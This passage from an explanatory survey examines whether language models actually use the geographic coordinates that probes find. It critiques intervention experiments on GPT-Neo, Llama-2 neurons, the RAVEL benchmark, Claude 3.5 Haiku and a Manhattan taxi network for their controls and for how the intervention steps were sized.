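Steps of equal length aren't always comparable, because hidden states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. A step of length 10 may be ordinary in one direction and far outside the normal range in another. *Represented but misread* (2026), which steers models along a direction for the authorship of a text, adds a second control that moves the same number of standard deviations along each direction. It then ranks the real direction's effect among those of the controls, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/101.

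The best direction for reading a property may also be a poor one for changing it. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, latitude plus fame and fame alone. A probe recovers latitude with the weights (1, −1), which cancel the fame. Moving a place 20 degrees north along this direction adds (10, −10) to its hidden state. This gives the right latitude but also lowers fame by 10 units, which affects any later layer that depends on fame. If northern and southern places are equally famous on average and their average latitudes differ by 20 degrees, the difference between their average hidden states is (20, 0), and adding it changes only the latitude.

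### Moving cities in GPT-Neo

Chen and colleagues ran the best-known interventions on real places. They took the coordinate probes they had trained on GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2 and asked how the probe's loss L, its error for a given target, depends on each entry of the hidden state. Then they changed the hidden state in small steps:

h(next) = h − ∂L/∂h

Each step brings the predicted position closer to the target. Adding the gradient instead of subtracting it pushes the prediction further away.

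In their first experiment, the researchers trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer, then altered hidden states in earlier layers. They did not test the effect on the model's written output. The classifier's accuracy rose steadily as the altered states moved towards the cities' true coordinates and fell as they moved away, while random noise made no difference. When the researchers moved Tokyo's hidden state towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its answer.

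This is weak evidence that GPT-Neo uses the coordinates. Since each layer only adds to the hidden state, a change made halfway through the network is still present at the end unless later layers cancel it. The classifier is itself a probe, and a city's coordinates are a good predictor of its country, so the classifier would respond to Tokyo's new position even if no layer in between had used it. The rise in accuracy is also unsurprising, since the researchers put the true location into the state that the classifier takes as input.

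The second experiment is more informative because the model had to produce the answer. The prompt was a city and its district, followed by "is located in the country of". Chen and colleagues changed the hidden state of the place name's last token after layer 12 of 24, in 80 steps, and had GPT-Neo predict the next word. The change could affect the answer only if attention carried some of it from the place name to the end of the prompt.

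| Change in | Towards the true coordinates | Away from them |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.0018 | −0.4959 |
| Share of cities with the right country in the top five | +0.0035 | −0.6984 |
| Score (logit) of the right country | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

Chen and colleagues conjecture that better coordinates could help little because the model was already performing close to its best, and that removing the spatial information caused the collapse.

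The first half of this explanation is doubtful. Moving away brought accuracy nearly to zero, so GPT-Neo must have started at about 50%, giving the wrong next word, and perhaps the wrong country, for half of the cities. If its answers depended on the position that the probe reads, correcting that position should have fixed many of these errors, but it fixed the answer for about one city in 550. Some of the errors are probably not geographic ("the" is a natural word to put before "United States"), and the model may have read the country from earlier tokens or layers. The gain is still tiny, although its p-value, close to zero over 100 repetitions, indicates that it is reproducible.

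### Removed or damaged?

The collapse could mean that the intervention removed geographic information that GPT-Neo needed. It could equally mean that the intervention broke the hidden state, as deleting 738 random directions broke BERT's. Chen and colleagues report no random change for comparison in the next-word test; they used random noise only in the classifier experiment.

Size is a particular problem here because the pushes towards and away from the target differ in length. Suppose that the probe is linear with a squared-error loss, and that each step changes the error by a tenth. Eighty steps towards the target get progressively shorter and shrink the error to 0.0002 of its original size, while eighty steps away multiply it by 1.1⁸⁰, or about 2,000. An initial error of 5 degrees would grow to about 10,000 degrees, far outside the range of valid coordinates. With the great-circle loss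 the error cannot exceed 20,000 km, but a push to the far side of the world is still much longer than a correction of a few hundred kilometres. A longer push would do more damage in any direction, so the asymmetry in the table does not need a geographic explanation.

An accuracy of zero also doesn't show which wrong answers the model gave. If GPT-Neo named the countries where the probe now placed the cities, that would be strong evidence that it uses an internal map. If it produced unrelated words, the hidden state was probably broken.

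A matched random change would settle only part of this. A random direction in a 2,048-dimensional space mostly misses the few directions in which place names differ, and the later layers may be most sensitive to those. A stricter control would push along the gradient of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates or on some other property of cities. That change would be as disruptive as the real one but have no geographic meaning.

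Even a well-aimed change can push a model outside the range of states it normally produces. When *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model between states that lie on a curve, moving in a straight line gave predictions far from any the model was supposed to make, while following the curve kept them much closer. If GPT-Neo stores places on a globe, the straight path from Tokyo to Buenos Aires runs through the Earth, and its halfway point is about 800 km from the centre, where no city's hidden state would be. This might be one reason Tokyo's scores shifted without the answer changing.

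Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, treats the study as an example of the kind of intervention the debate needs. He also notes that both models were trained only to predict text, without the human feedback that later chat models receive.

### Neurons that follow latitude

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for signs that Llama-2 uses the geography that probes find by examining its individual neurons, the units inside each layer's MLP. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the hidden state as input and adds a vector back to it. They searched for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. These neurons tracked the true locations of cities and landmarks fairly well.

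In "Language Models Represent Space and Time", Gurnee and Tegmark report individual neurons that respond to the coordinates of places. They call this very strong evidence that the model uses spatial features, since no one had trained the neurons on coordinates. It is better evidence than the probe alone, because the neurons are part of the model and the probe is trained separately. But a neuron that responds to latitude may still contribute little to the output, or may respond to something correlated with latitude, such as climate.

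Gurnee and Tegmark set one neuron at a time to zero in Llama-2-7B, ran the model on Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten passages where this most increased the loss on the next token. For one space neuron in layer 20, all ten concerned climate or temperature. The loss rose most, by 2.1, in a sentence about a town with a dry tropical savanna climate, where the model had to predict the climate code "Aw". The probability of the right code fell to about an eighth of its original value. For another neuron in the same layer, the next word was "Europe" in five of the ten passages, including one that describes Mount Etna as among the tallest active volcanoes in Europe.

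So these neurons affect the output in passages related to geography, but the second one looks more like a marker for a continent than a coordinate. The lists also contain only the worst-affected passages, without the average effect or a comparison with other neurons, and one could list the ten worst-affected passages for almost any neuron.

Gurnee and Tegmark's more detailed steering experiment used a time neuron, one that correlated with the release dates of songs, films and books. They held it at a series of fixed values while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19". Changing the value changed the predicted decade for each work they tried. They also compared the neuron with nine others from the same layer. They did not publish the same test for a space neuron. They conjecture that such features underlie a causal world model, but say that they do not show this.

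### Swapping one fact about a city

Copying values that the model itself has produced is a cleaner way to avoid impossible hidden states. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on this idea, with 3,552 cities and Llama-2-7B as the target model. The researchers give the model "Paris is in the continent of" and replace one part of its hidden state with the same part from a run on "Tokyo is a large city". If the answer changes from Europe to Asia, that part encodes the continent. They make the same swap for "People in Paris speak". If the answer is still French, the part encodes the continent separately from the language.

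The score for each attribute averages two shares:

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

Cause is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute to the other city's value, and Iso is the share of swaps that leave the other attributes unchanged. A method that does nothing gets a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, so it scores 0.5. Copying the entire hidden state also scores about 0.5, with the two values reversed. The collapse in GPT-Neo was not tested with a check like Iso, which a broken hidden state would fail.

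The attributes include latitude, longitude, country, language, time zone and continent. The best method in the benchmark searches for directions that have the intended effects on the output when swapped, whereas a probe selects directions by how well they predict a label.

A model that uses a map shouldn't be expected to separate geographic attributes perfectly, though. If it works out a city's time zone from a stored position, changing Paris's longitude to Tokyo's should change its time zone too. Failure to isolate longitude might therefore be a sign that the model uses a map, and Huang and colleagues themselves regard inseparable attributes as a clue to how the model organises its knowledge.

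Later benchmarks use this method. *MIB* (2025) keeps only country, continent and language, which are all groups a city belongs to. *SAEBench* (2025) applies the method to sparse autoencoders. It tests whether copying a few features from Tokyo to Paris makes the model place Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, experimented on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. When they suppressed a group of features that represent Texas and activated the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. Suppressing the Dallas features led it to name other state capitals.

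This is much better evidence of use than the GPT-Neo results, because the answer changed to the specific place that the intervention implied. But it only shows that the model uses state membership, since nothing in the experiment depends on where California lies. Lindsey and colleagues also chose this example as a success case, and say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

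### Positions described in a prompt

A single relation word could explain the steering results in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, but An and colleagues also intervened on their longer prompts.

For the program-execution task, researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two prompts that differed in one operation, such as "move left" instead of "move right", and copied activations from one run into the other. The output shifted towards the answer for the prompt the activations came from. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 of 28 and minimal in the final layers. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to find features tied to spatial variables and switched off the most important ones. Accuracy fell by 14.5% in program execution and by 29% in the task about headings, while switching off other features had a negligible effect.

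One study concludes that spatial representations affect a model's behaviour but are fragmented and only weakly integrated into its decisions. Features overlapped by 12 to 18% between tasks.

The result for headings does not support even this much. Before the intervention, the model answered at most 28% of those questions correctly, barely above chance, so the 29% fall must be relative, to about 20% at best. The model was guessing both before and after the intervention, though its preference among the options may have changed.

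The program execution result is more solid, since the model got most of those questions right. But patching copies everything that differs between the two runs, including the changed word, so it does not isolate a position. The fading effect in late layers is also ambiguous. The last token's hidden state after the last layer fully determines the answer, so replacing it would always have an effect if the two prompts had different answers. The researchers must therefore have patched other tokens or only part of the state, and by the late layers attention may already have passed on the information needed for the answer.

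### A street map that a model uses

The most convincing intervention on places comes from the Manhattan network in *World Modeling in Transformers*. The network's input is a taxi ride, written as a start, a destination and a list of moves. For each intersection, the researchers computed a direction in hidden-state space by subtracting the average hidden state over all intersections from the average for that intersection.

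They then tested whether changing the network's representation of the taxi's position would change its next move. With the taxi at an intersection next to its destination, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the hidden state in layer 11 and added the direction of another intersection, also next to the destination but requiring a different move. The network chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the change, and did so in 8% of cases with directions for random intersections. Random intersections are a better control than random noise because they are also positions the taxi could have been in. Directions taken from a linear probe produced the right move in at most 59% of cases, although the probe identified the current intersection with 98% accuracy.

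Strengthening the model's representation of the correct position also helped, unlike in GPT-Neo. When the researchers added the true intersection's direction after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3% in one hard test, and the taxi reached its goal more often in another.

The network uses these directions to identify intersections. A linear probe also recovered the intersections' latitude and longitude from them with an R² of 0.988, but the researchers state that they have not shown that the network uses these coordinates. The network steers using a separate circular representation of the bearing to the destination. Changing this "compass" made the taxi follow the chosen bearing, with a typical deviation of 18 degrees. Without it, the taxi still made legal moves but rarely reached distant destinations.

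Other networks may not store a position at all. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, researchers erased the hidden states of all past moves at the input to each layer. One grid-trained network no longer needed these states by layer 8, so it had already combined the moves into a position. Others recovered only gradually from layer to layer, which suggests that they keep recomputing their position.

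For real coordinates in an ordinary language model, the test would have to be graded. Moving a city's encoded position twice as far north should change the model's answers twice as much, and shift them towards places at the new latitude. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) developed such a method for grammar in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*. They edited the models' encoding of how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another, and the models' preferences shifted accordingly. The same internal vectors also encoded an error signal that could have driven learning from examples in the prompt, but the models did not use it when producing text.
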